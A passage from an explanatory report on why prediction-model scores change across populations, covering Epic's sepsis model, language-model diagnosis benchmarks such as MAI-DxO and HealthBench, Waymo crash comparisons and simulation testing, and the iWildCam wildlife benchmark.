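In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so its output can rise because a doctor already suspects an infection. The top row of the table therefore includes many alerts that gave doctors no new information.

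Having less information early in a stay also lowers the AUC. To measure this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they removed the later predictions. Epic's fell by 0.15, so about 0.09 of that drop may come from making predictions earlier and 0.06 from the model's reliance on what doctors had done. Epic's AUC of 0.47 may also slightly understate its performance. Each stay counted by its highest score, and patients who developed sepsis typically met the criteria within 5 hours, while the others typically stayed 86 hours. A patient without sepsis whose doctors placed none of these orders therefore had much longer to record a high score.

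Few of the alerts could change a patient's care. In the 2021 evaluation, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one in every 38 stays with an alert. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study that found patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the model.

### The newer version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of algorithm, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems, including patients who only came to the emergency department.

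| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median stay of patients without sepsis | 0.7 days | 1.0 day | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |
| AUC before criteria met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before doctors acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

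The new version beat the original at all four systems, and its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers excluded predictions made after doctors had acted. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the same systems, so neither the 0.63 from Michigan nor Epic's figure was a good guide to how it would perform at other hospitals.

Most of the variation in AUC between hospitals probably comes from differences in their patients. At Emory and MetroHealth, more than half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, and a model can easily rank most of them below someone who is seriously ill. Michigan and Oregon supplied data only from large teaching hospitals that treat complicated cases. Wong and colleagues add that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins in hospital than when patients arrive with it. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were less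 likely to be right than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

The published sensitivity also leaves out some patients, as the eye-screening figures did. The new version gives no reliable prediction in the first hour until a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These people made up 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan. At the threshold where the model found 60% of the remaining cases, it found about 42% of all Michigan cases. Many of the excluded patients were presumably very ill on arrival, so an alert might have added little.

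In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new version of the sepsis model in the background during 31,951 stays in the Boston area, without showing staff its alerts. The AUC was 0.86 overall and 0.87 for patients under 34. It was lowest, at 0.75, for patients over 69, who made up 24% of the stays but 52% of the sepsis cases.

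Given the number of patients in each of the three age groups, 36% of the pairs of a sick and a healthy person came from the same group, with an average AUC of 0.82. By the pair formula, the other 64% must have averaged about 0.88 to give 0.86 overall. The mix of ages therefore added about 0.04 to the overall AUC, much less than it added for QRISK3.

Tuttle and colleagues also evaluated the model hour by hour. For each hour, starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest recent score and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The AUC averaged 0.62 across hours, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. When they simulated silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53 because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones.

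Wong and colleagues found a much higher AUC, 0.75 to 0.86, when they counted individual predictions. One possible reason is that they appear to have pooled predictions from all hours of a stay. Most sepsis begins early, and scores are highest soon after arrival, so ranking new arrivals above patients who have been in hospital for days raises a pooled AUC. Averaging the hourly AUCs removes this advantage, just as calculating QRISK3's score within one age group removes the advantage of age. Tuttle and colleagues also used the version without local adjustment, which may explain some of the difference. Neither study tested whether the alerts saved lives.

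### Telling a new case mix from a failing model

When a model's AUC changes at a new hospital, the patients may be harder or easier to rank, or the model may be less valid there. Statisticians separate these explanations by calculating the AUC the model would have among the new patients if its predicted risks were correct. Yvonne Vergouwe and colleagues introduced a version of this, the case-mix-corrected AUC, in 2010. The evaluator randomly simulates an outcome for each new patient from their predicted risk, calculates the AUC, and repeats this many times.

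van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, describe a formula that gives the same answer without simulation. If two patients have predicted risks p and q, the chance that the first falls ill and the second does not is p × (1 − q). The evaluator adds up these chances over all pairs, in both orders. The model-based AUC is the share of the total that comes from pairs in which the patient who falls ill has the higher predicted risk, again with ties counting as half. The calculation uses no real outcomes from the new hospital, so a failure of the model there cannot affect it.

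In the earlier example, where the score uses only whether a patient is old or young, suppose that 10% of the original population falls ill. An old person's risk is then 25% and a young person's about 1.6%. In a clinic where 80% of patients are old, the model-based AUC is 0.62. If the observed AUC is also 0.62, case mix explains the whole drop from 0.80, and the predicted risks may still be right. If the observed AUC is 0.55, the score is also performing 0.07 worse than case mix explains.

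Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, add another benchmark, the AUC after refitting the model on the new patients. Refitting keeps the same predictors but estimates their weights again, so this AUC shows roughly how well those predictors could do in the new group. They applied both benchmarks to a model that uses age and two signs of brain function to predict death within six months of a serious head injury. The model had an AUC of 0.71 in the trial it was developed on, and they tested it on 14 other groups of patients, four of which appear here.

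| Patients from | Observed AUC | Model-based AUC | Refitted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN study | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT II study | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| HIT I study | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| APOE study | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The observed AUCs in SLIN and HIT II are almost the same, but the model performed closer to what was expected in SLIN. The patients there were more alike, and the model did about as well as anyone could expect. The patients in HIT II were more varied, which should have raised the AUC to 0.77, so the model underperformed. In HIT I, the case mix hid a weakness in the model, since refitting would have raised the AUC to 0.79. The observed AUC was slightly above the original 0.71, which could have made the model seem to work well there. In the APOE patients, by contrast, the predictors separated survivors from the rest better than the model's own risks implied.

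Nieboer and colleagues found the same masking in a simulation where the new patients were 1.5 times as varied as the old ones and the link between predictor and disease was weaker. The AUC stayed at 0.92, while the model-based AUC was 0.96. A proposed one-step significance test of whether a model can move to a new population flagged almost none of these failures. It more often rejected a model with correct weights when the new patients were more alike than the old ones.

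In 2015, Debray and colleagues proposed a fuller procedure, which Nieboer and colleagues summarise. An evaluator first compares the two sets of patients by training a second model to predict which set each patient came from and by measuring how widely the predicted risks vary in each set. The evaluator then tests the original model and interprets its score in light of the comparison. Rafferty and Rajan similarly trained a network to recognise which collection a chest X-ray came from.

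The drop can also be split into a part due to case mix and a part due to the model. Van Klaveren and colleagues developed a head-injury model on patients from European hospitals, where its expected AUC was 0.85. Outside Europe, the case mix alone would have lowered this to 0.83. After they adjusted the predicted risks to fit patients' outcomes there, the expected AUC was 0.78, so most of the loss came from the model. *Model-Based ROC Curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2021) extends the idea from the single figure to the whole curve of sensitivity against false alarms.

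These methods require individual patients' data and predicted risks that are accurate probabilities, at least in the original population. An evaluator would first have to correct the outputs of a model like EchoNext-Mini, whose predicted risks were far too high even in its own test set. Wong and colleagues did not report a case-mix-corrected AUC for the sepsis model, so it is still unknown how much of the gap between 0.82 in Michigan and 0.92 in Cleveland comes from the patients.

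In the CRISK study, Livingstone and colleagues came close to refitting QRISK3 by estimating new weights for the same predictors on the other two thirds of the database. Among women aged 75 to 84, the new model's C-statistic was 0.614, compared with 0.613 for QRISK3. They fitted the weights to adults of all ages, so a model fitted only to older people might do a little better. But wrong weights are unlikely to be the main reason for the low score. A tool that ranks 75-year-olds much better would probably need information that QRISK3 does not use.

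## Diagnosis by language models: published puzzles and ordinary cases

The sepsis and heart-risk scores each estimate the chance of one kind of event. A language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text and answers in ordinary language, can propose any diagnosis for any patient, so its intended-use population could be everyone who sees a doctor. That population is hard to sample, so researchers have often used the case reports that medical journals publish to teach doctors, many of which are puzzles. A test set of puzzles can misrepresent a clinic as badly as a set of easy cases, and it may distort the scores of the doctors in a comparison more than the model's score.

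### A simulated patient

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) turned 304 consecutive case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), published from 2017 to 2025, into interactive exercises. Each exercise opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The player, a doctor or a program, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis.

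A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case report and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. Players often asked for tests that the original doctors hadn't done. The Gatekeeper at first answered "not available", but this hinted that the player was on the wrong track, so the researchers had it invent a plausible result instead. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its answers flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

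Another language model, the Judge, compares the player's diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Doctors who graded 112 diagnoses disagreed with the Judge on five, and in four of those they thought it too strict. The benchmark also adds up the cost of each investigation, counting $300 per visit plus the price of each test used, taken from a US health system's published list.

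Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play five doctors who debate each step. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks for mistakes.

### The 2025 results

The researchers recruited 21 doctors, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. To stop them from finding the published answers, the researchers barred search engines, language models and other online medical sources. The doctors worked on the 56 most recent cases, which the team had set aside while developing MAI-DxO, while the programs worked on all 304. The programs tended to do slightly better on the 56, so testing them on the full set did not give them an advantage.

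| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from o3 itself, and the panel of simulated doctors mainly saved money. King and Nori described the best version as more than four times as accurate as a group of experienced physicians in their public announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*.

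That comparison is harsh on the doctors because NEJM cases often need several specialists, and these doctors were generalists who would normally refer such a patient. The best of the 21 solved 41%. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the group lacked specialists and was barred from using reference sources, and write that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of cases.

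### Ordinary emergency cases

Reuters, in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), reported that a larger study was published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes two changes that improved the comparison. Some doctors could now use textbooks and the internet on the NEJM cases, and the researchers added more typical cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a public collection of emergency-department records from a Boston hospital. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that there were 325 added records and gives the exact scores.

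| | 304 NEJM cases | 325 emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | 80.3% |
| Doctors | 36.1% with references, 22% without | 46.8% |
| MAI-DxO's lead (over doctors with references on NEJM cases) | 47 points | 33.5 points |

MAI-DxO scored three points lower on the ordinary cases. That drop could be chance, because with about 300 cases in each set, the margin of error on each of its scores is roughly four points. The doctors scored almost 11 points higher on those cases, which accounts for about four fifths of the fall in MAI-DxO's lead.

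Microsoft AI's announcement does not make clear whether the doctors had references for the emergency cases. If they had none, their score should be compared with the 22% that doctors scored on the NEJM cases without references. On that basis, the AI's lead shrank from 61 points on the NEJM cases to 33.5 on the emergency cases, and the easier cases raised the doctors' score by about 25 points, compared with the 14 points that references added on the NEJM cases. Giving the doctors references might have narrowed the gap on the emergency cases further.

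The system may have done no better on ordinary patients because its score on them has a ceiling unrelated to difficulty. Journals publish puzzles that somebody has solved, usually with a definite final test, and the report contains the clues that led to the diagnosis. An emergency record can be sparse, and its recorded diagnosis can be vague or wrong, so even a perfect diagnostician would lose points. Some published cases may also have been in a language model's training data. Nori and colleagues tested for this in 2025 and found similar accuracy on the newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training ended, so memorization is unlikely to explain the high NEJM score.

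### How the mix of cases changes the lead

A model's lead over doctors is a weighted average, just like its accuracy:

lead = (share of group 1 × lead on group 1) + (share of group 2 × lead on group 2) + …

A single figure such as "more than twice as accurate" therefore holds only for one mix of cases. Most people who see a doctor have simpler conditions than those likely to appear in either of Microsoft's sets. Suppose a clinic's patients fall into three groups, and both the doctors and MAI-DxO correctly diagnose 95% of the simple cases. The share of patients in each group and the 95% are invented.

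| | Share of patients | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles like the NEJM cases | 2% | 83% | 36% |
| Cases like the emergency set | 28% | 80% | 47% |
| Simple cases | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| **All patients** | 100% | 91% | 80% |

The system's lead over the doctors in this clinic is about 10 points, and it would disappear if the system were about 15 points worse than they are on the simple cases. A gap that large is possible even though the program solves most NEJM puzzles, because the developers tuned MAI-DxO on 248 such puzzles, where suspecting an unusual disease often helps find the right diagnosis. In a clinic, the same tendency could lead it to look for a rare infection in a patient with a cold.

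### Patients that neither score covers

The 2025 preprint's greatest limitation, which the paper reports, is that none of the NEJM patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the researchers could not measure false positives. Accuracy on this set therefore resembles sensitivity, and specificity cannot be calculated.

As with the heart-valve and cancer tests, how far to trust a warning when serious disease is rare depends largely on the missing figure, the rate of false warnings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tired patients have a serious illness and the system finds 83% of them. If it also gives false warnings for 1% of the other patients, about 63% of its warnings are right. If it gives them for 10%, only about one warning in seven is right. A system that scores 83% on puzzles could have either rate of false warnings.

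The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but Microsoft AI's announcement gives only one accuracy figure for them and no false-alarm rate. ICT&health calls them "admission records". If that means only patients admitted to the hospital, the set omits those whom doctors examined and sent home, who make up most patients in American emergency departments.

Over-testing is hard to see for a similar reason. The benchmark charges the player for each test, which discourages ordering everything, but all the NEJM patients needed a thorough investigation. Someone with a tension headache may need only one $300 visit. MAI-DxO stops once its panel is confident enough, so it might stop early for such a patient or spend its usual $2,396. The price list also leaves out discomfort, waiting and the risks of invasive procedures, which Nori and colleagues name as further burdens. And when a player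 orders an unnecessary scan, the Gatekeeper invents a result that fits the rest of the case. Real scans sometimes show a harmless lump that leads to a biopsy, but the simulator probably produces few such findings.

The scoring also works poorly for patients with several unrelated problems. If a player names the right disease and adds an unrelated one, the answer scores three points on the Judge's scale, which counts as wrong. This rule is the closest the benchmark comes to penalising a false alarm. It suits a published case with a single answer, but many older patients have two unrelated problems.

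Few health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant resemble a case that has already baffled hospital doctors. Microsoft analysed more than half a million such conversations in January 2026 and found that about 40% were requests for information about symptoms, conditions and treatments. Nearly one in five involved a person's own symptoms, test results or condition. Among the questions about symptoms and managing conditions, one in seven was on behalf of somebody else, such as a child or an ageing parent.

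### HealthBench: conversations instead of cases

*HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, comes closer to these users. It contains 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health worker. Language models wrote most of them from scenarios that doctors specified. Others came from doctors who were trying to make models fail, or from questions that people commonly type into search engines. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply.

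The team worked with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. For each conversation, doctors listed criteria a good reply should meet and faults it should avoid, and gave each item a point value. A language model checks the reply against this list, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. The conversations fall into seven themes: emergencies, uncertainty, missing context, differences between countries, work with health data, fitting the reply to a lay or professional reader, and choosing the right level of detail. The emergency theme includes people who do not need urgent care, so a model that sends everyone to hospital loses points, a check that MAI-DxO's NEJM score lacks.

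HealthBench's cases are varied but not representative of real use. Its designers chose the share of each theme, and most of its users are invented. A model that scores 60% earned 60% of the available points on this mix, which does not mean that 60% of real users would get a good answer.

One subset of the benchmark, HealthBench Consensus, keeps only 34 criteria and applies each one only to conversations where a majority of the doctors consulted agreed that it mattered. This leaves 3,671 conversations and makes the scoring more trustworthy, but ignores anything doctors disagree about. The other subset, HealthBench Hard, consists of 1,000 conversations that the strongest models of the time handled badly.

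### What a score on the hard subset can tell

When OpenAI released the benchmark, its best model, o3, scored 60% on the full set and 32% on Hard. Hard makes up a fifth of the conversations, so o3 must have scored about 67% on the rest. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 46% on Hard, and companies have released several generations of models since.

The low scores on Hard are useful for comparing strong models, because models that do well on nearly every easy conversation differ mostly on the difficult ones. The replies that lose points also show developers what to improve. But the 32% doesn't measure how well a model would do with any actual group of users, for the same reason that the NEJM score doesn't measure how well it would do in any actual clinic.

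Choosing cases that models failed can also make later scores rise without any improvement in the model. Suppose a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, and it has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions well. A tester runs it once and keeps the 50 questions it got wrong, so its score on this "hard" subset is 0%. If the tester runs the same model on those questions again, it scores about 50%. The effect on HealthBench Hard must be much smaller, because real conversations differ in difficulty and selecting by the results of several models reduces the role of luck. Some of the gain on any such subset can still come from this effect.

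The subset also reflects the weaknesses of the models its designers used to choose it. A newer model with different weaknesses will score well on it, and the subset may leave out the conversations that this model handles worse than its predecessors. A developer who reported only the Hard score could miss a new fault in an easy conversation.

How cases are selected matters most when comparing people with models. Suppose a doctor and a model each get 80% of 1,000 cases right and make their mistakes independently. On the 200 cases the doctor got wrong, the doctor scores 0% and the model 80%. On the 200 the model got wrong, the scores are reversed. NEJM editors pick cases that are difficult and instructive for doctors, which favours the model. A set like HealthBench Hard would favour the doctors. Neither set would show who is better on ordinary patients. Cases for comparing the two should be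 chosen without regard to how well either did on them.

### Unstated assumptions

Even a perfect sample of cases would not show whether a model's correct answer leads a patient to the right decision. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) examines an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which people used language models to identify the condition in a medical scenario. Given scenarios written by doctors, the models alone named the right condition 95% of the time. When people talked to the models and then gave their own answer, 34% were right, no better than people without a model.

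Raman and colleagues divide the 61-point gap into three parts:

- 12 points arose because people described the problem less completely than doctors had.
- 19 points arose because a conversation took the place of a single question and answer.
- 30 points arose because the person, and not the model, had to reach the conclusion.

Only the first of these resembles the changes in case mix that explain so much elsewhere. The split may depend on the order in which the researchers changed the conditions, because a vague description probably does more harm in some kinds of exchange than in others. Bean's participants were members of the public working through written scenarios with 2024 models, so the figures may differ for sick people using current models. The 30-point difference is still a reason for caution about any score that counts only the model's answer.

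Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark designers publish a "BenchmarkCard" that states such assumptions, so that a hospital can compare them with its own circumstances. Part of a card for Microsoft's NEJM benchmark might look like this.

| | In the benchmark | In a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Who describes the problem | A short summary, then a language model answering in clinical language | A patient who may forget, misunderstand or leave things out |
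| Form of the exchange | Many steps of questions and tests | Many steps of questions and tests |
| Which patients | Published puzzles with serious disease | Mostly common or harmless complaints |
| What counts as success | The system names the right disease | A doctor or patient acts on the right advice |

The second row shows where the benchmark improves on single-question tests, and the other three show where its score may not carry over to deployment. A card can list only the assumptions its designer has noticed. Oakden-Rayner's method of deciding in advance which X-ray groups to label has the same weakness. But a card takes little work to write, and readers of the 2025 announcement would have learned from one that the test included no healthy patients.

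Raman and colleagues advise testing assumptions about the conversation, such as who describes the symptoms, by collecting real exchanges and measuring how far performance drops. Testing assumptions about what people do with the advice requires behavioural studies or randomised trials. The researchers suggest checking the conversation first because that takes fewer resources than a trial.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the system directly and researchers will compare its performance with doctors' independent assessments. If the study enrolls patients as they arrive, it could provide the missing false-alarm rate. The MIMIC records came from the same hospital, however, so a good result would not show how well the system performs on another hospital's patients.

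## Outside medicine: driverless cars and wildlife cameras

Driverless cars and wildlife cameras pose the same problem as medical tests, because the cases that matter most are too rare to have much effect on an average score. A driverless car spends nearly all its time on ordinary roads and very little near a closed lane full of workers. A motion-triggered camera in a forest mostly photographs common animals or nothing at all, while ecologists often care most about the rare species. Engineers who test cars include dangerous situations far more often than a car would meet them, then correct the result for the difference. A well-known wildlife benchmark keeps the images as the cameras took them and averages the scores differently.

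### Waymo's average and the closed lanes

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with no driver in several US cities. It reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The table shows crashes that injured anyone, regardless of fault.

| | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
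|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| **All** | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The 82% reduction depends on the mix of cities. San Francisco accounted for 30% of the miles but 54% of the crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance, and the reduction in the other four cities combined was 73%. The human figures also include a correction for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which the US road-safety regulator estimates at 32% of the total. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74%. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million earlier miles and a different kind of crash, also found that Waymo crashed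 less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's statement, which calls the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working.

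Waymo had already tried to fix the problem by stopping freeway rides and recalling the software after its cars entered construction zones in May. NHTSA's recall letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles that might drive into a closed zone and continue at speed. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents behind the recall. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the DMV says the November incidents came after the corrective actions.

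The crash record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do on the surface streets of these cities. It provides no evidence about freeways, because Waymo has driven few miles on them and leaves them out of the comparison. Including them might not have revealed the problem, because crash counts leave out near misses and the company says there were no collisions or injuries in the November closure.

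Injury crashes in road closures would barely have changed the average. If one mile in every 10,000 ran through a closure, and Waymo's cars had injury crashes there at 100 times the average human rate, that would add about ten crashes to the roughly 182 they had over 271.3 million miles. The reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would go from 82% to 81%.

The DMV's finding supports only the narrower conclusion that Waymo's software sometimes drives into closed lanes and that the first repair did not fix the problem. It doesn't give a failure rate, because that also requires the number of closures the cars handled correctly. Thirteen failures in 100 closures would be alarming, and 13 in 100,000 much less so, though a regulator might still act when the people at risk are workers on foot.

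California banned Waymo from freeways but let its surface-street service continue, much as the FDA can narrow a medical device's intended use. That seems sensible. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to freeways. More safe miles on city streets would not provide that proof.

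The crash record has another weakness. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer notes that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so older versions drove many of the miles. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, and that splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to compare.

### Testing rare situations without billions of miles

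Driving until enough accidents happen is a very slow way to test driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, started from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rate × n), which falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. A fleet would therefore need to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes.

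Engineers can instead sample dangerous situations far more often than they occur and give each result less weight to compensate. Statisticians call this importance sampling. For n tests, the estimate is

failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × sum over all tests of (1 if the car failed, 0 if not) × (real frequency of the situation ÷ its frequency in the test).

Suppose rare situations make up 1% of driving but half of a 10,000-run test. The car fails in 20% of the rare situations and 0.1% of the ordinary ones.

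| | Runs | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare situations | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 | 20 |
| Ordinary situations | 5,000 | 5 | 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98 | 9.9 |
| **All** | 10,000 | 1,005 | | 29.9 |

The raw failure rate is 1,005 in 10,000, or 10.05%. The weighted rate, which is the rate the car would have on real roads, is 29.9 in 10,000, or 0.30%. A reader who saw only the raw figure would think the car fails 34 times as often as it does.

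Enrichment can add too many rare situations to a test. The next table keeps the 10,000 runs and the two failure rates but changes the share of rare situations.

| Share of rare situations in the test | Margin of error, overall rate of 0.30% | Margin of error, rare-situation rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as on the road | ±0.10 points | ±7.8 points |
| 11% | ±0.07 points | ±2.3 points |
| 50% | ±0.09 points | ±1.1 points |

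The overall failure rate is estimated most precisely when about 11% of the test runs are rare situations. Ordinary driving still causes a third of the failures in this example, and a test that is half rare situations has fewer ordinary runs in which to find them. Each ordinary failure then counts 99 times as much as a rare one, so one more or one fewer noticeably changes the estimate. If the car never failed in ordinary driving, the half-and-half test would match the precision of road-like sampling with about a fiftieth of the runs. The method therefore saves the most runs when testers know which situations cause the failures.

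### Simulated traffic that turns dangerous

Rare, dangerous situations in real traffic arise from so many combinations of speed, distance and other drivers' behaviour that testers can't list them all. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained a neural network to find them.

The simulated traffic behaves as recorded human drivers do most of the time. When the network classifies a moment as critical, it makes another vehicle more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in front of the car under test. If human drivers would cut in there once in 10,000 times and the simulated driver does so once in ten, any crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. When the network raises the odds of several manoeuvres in a row, these fractions are multiplied together.

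Training such a network is hard because almost every second of driving is uneventful, and the network learns nothing about crashes from those seconds. The team removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, which is why the title includes the word "dense".

They then tested a real car on a highway track and an urban track. The tracks had no other traffic, and a computer fed simulated vehicles into the car's software as if they were there. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would have. If the same gain applied to fatal crashes, the 8.8 billion miles would shrink to between 88,000 and 8.8 million. The test car ran open-source driving software, so the results support the method but give little information about any commercial taxi.

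Later work from the same university has focused on the traffic model. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), Yan and colleagues trained simulated drivers on recordings of real traffic and checked that they crashed about as often as people do, and in the same ways. The less closely the simulated drivers match real ones, the less accurate the weights are. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng argue that the scarcity of dangerous events also makes driving software harder to train.

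Mcity, the university's test track, has proposed a two-part assessment. The first part, like a driving-licence exam, tests whether the car can handle chosen situations. The second estimates its crash rate in simulated traffic. Construction closures belong in the first part, because a regulator can test whether a car handles them without knowing how common they are. If a car gets through 300 varied closures without a failure, its true failure rate on similar closures is below 1% with 95% confidence.

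### When nobody knows the real frequencies

An overall crash rate does require the real frequencies, and an error in them goes straight into the result. In the worked example, if rare situations are really 2% of driving and not 1%, the true failure rate is

(0.02 × 20%) + (0.98 × 0.1%) = 0.50%.

The tester would still report 0.30%. Running a million more tests would narrow the margin of error around the wrong number.

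Even plain crash counts are hard to compare without data on how often people drive in each condition. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the miles its own cars drive there. It would like to do the same for time of day, because crashes are more frequent late at night, but the human mileage figures are annual averages. The comparison therefore understates Waymo's advantage if its taxis drive a larger share of their miles at night than people do, and overstates it if the share is smaller.

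Weighting can correct the proportions of situations in a test, but it can't account for a situation the testers never included, so the estimate leaves out any failures there. A simulator built from recordings of open freeways might contain no closures, and the car would then get a misleadingly high score. Hospitals have the same problem when a rare disease is missing from their records. Finding these missing cases depends on watching the system in use.

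### Wildlife cameras at new sites

Ecologists strap cameras to trees to learn which animals live in an area, and use image classifiers to sort the photographs. A classifier trained on one set of cameras has to work on others, with different backgrounds, lighting, camera angles and animals. WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmarks by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, includes this problem as iWildCam. It has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, sorted into 182 categories. Nearly all the categories are animal species, and one is for photographs that show no animal.

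The team trained a standard network on photographs from 243 of the cameras, then tested it separately on other photographs from those cameras and on photographs from 48 cameras not used in training.

| | Same cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all photographs | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| Average F1 score over species | 47.0% | 31.0% |

The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for one species, and equals 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + misses). Averaging it over species gives a rare antelope as much weight as the most common animal, just as balanced accuracy gave rare skin diseases as much weight as common ones. At the new sites, the average F1 score fell by 16 points, while accuracy fell by only 4 because most images are empty or show common animals.

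Koh and colleagues had good reason to choose the average over species as the main score, because protected animals are rare by definition and often the most important to monitor. But the 16-point drop may not come entirely from the network doing worse on the same animals, because F1, unlike balanced accuracy, depends on how common each species is. If a network recognises 80% of the photographs of a deer species and mistakes 1% of all other photographs for it, its F1 for that species will be lower where the deer is rarer, even if both rates stay the same.

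| In 1,000 photographs | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled as this deer | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer in 10% of photographs | 80 | 9 | 20 | 85% |
| Deer in 1% of photographs | 8 | 9.9 | 2 | 57% |

The network classifies every photograph the same way in both rows, so the 28-point drop comes from the change in the mix of photographs. New cameras record different mixes of animals, which may also explain some of the iWildCam drop.

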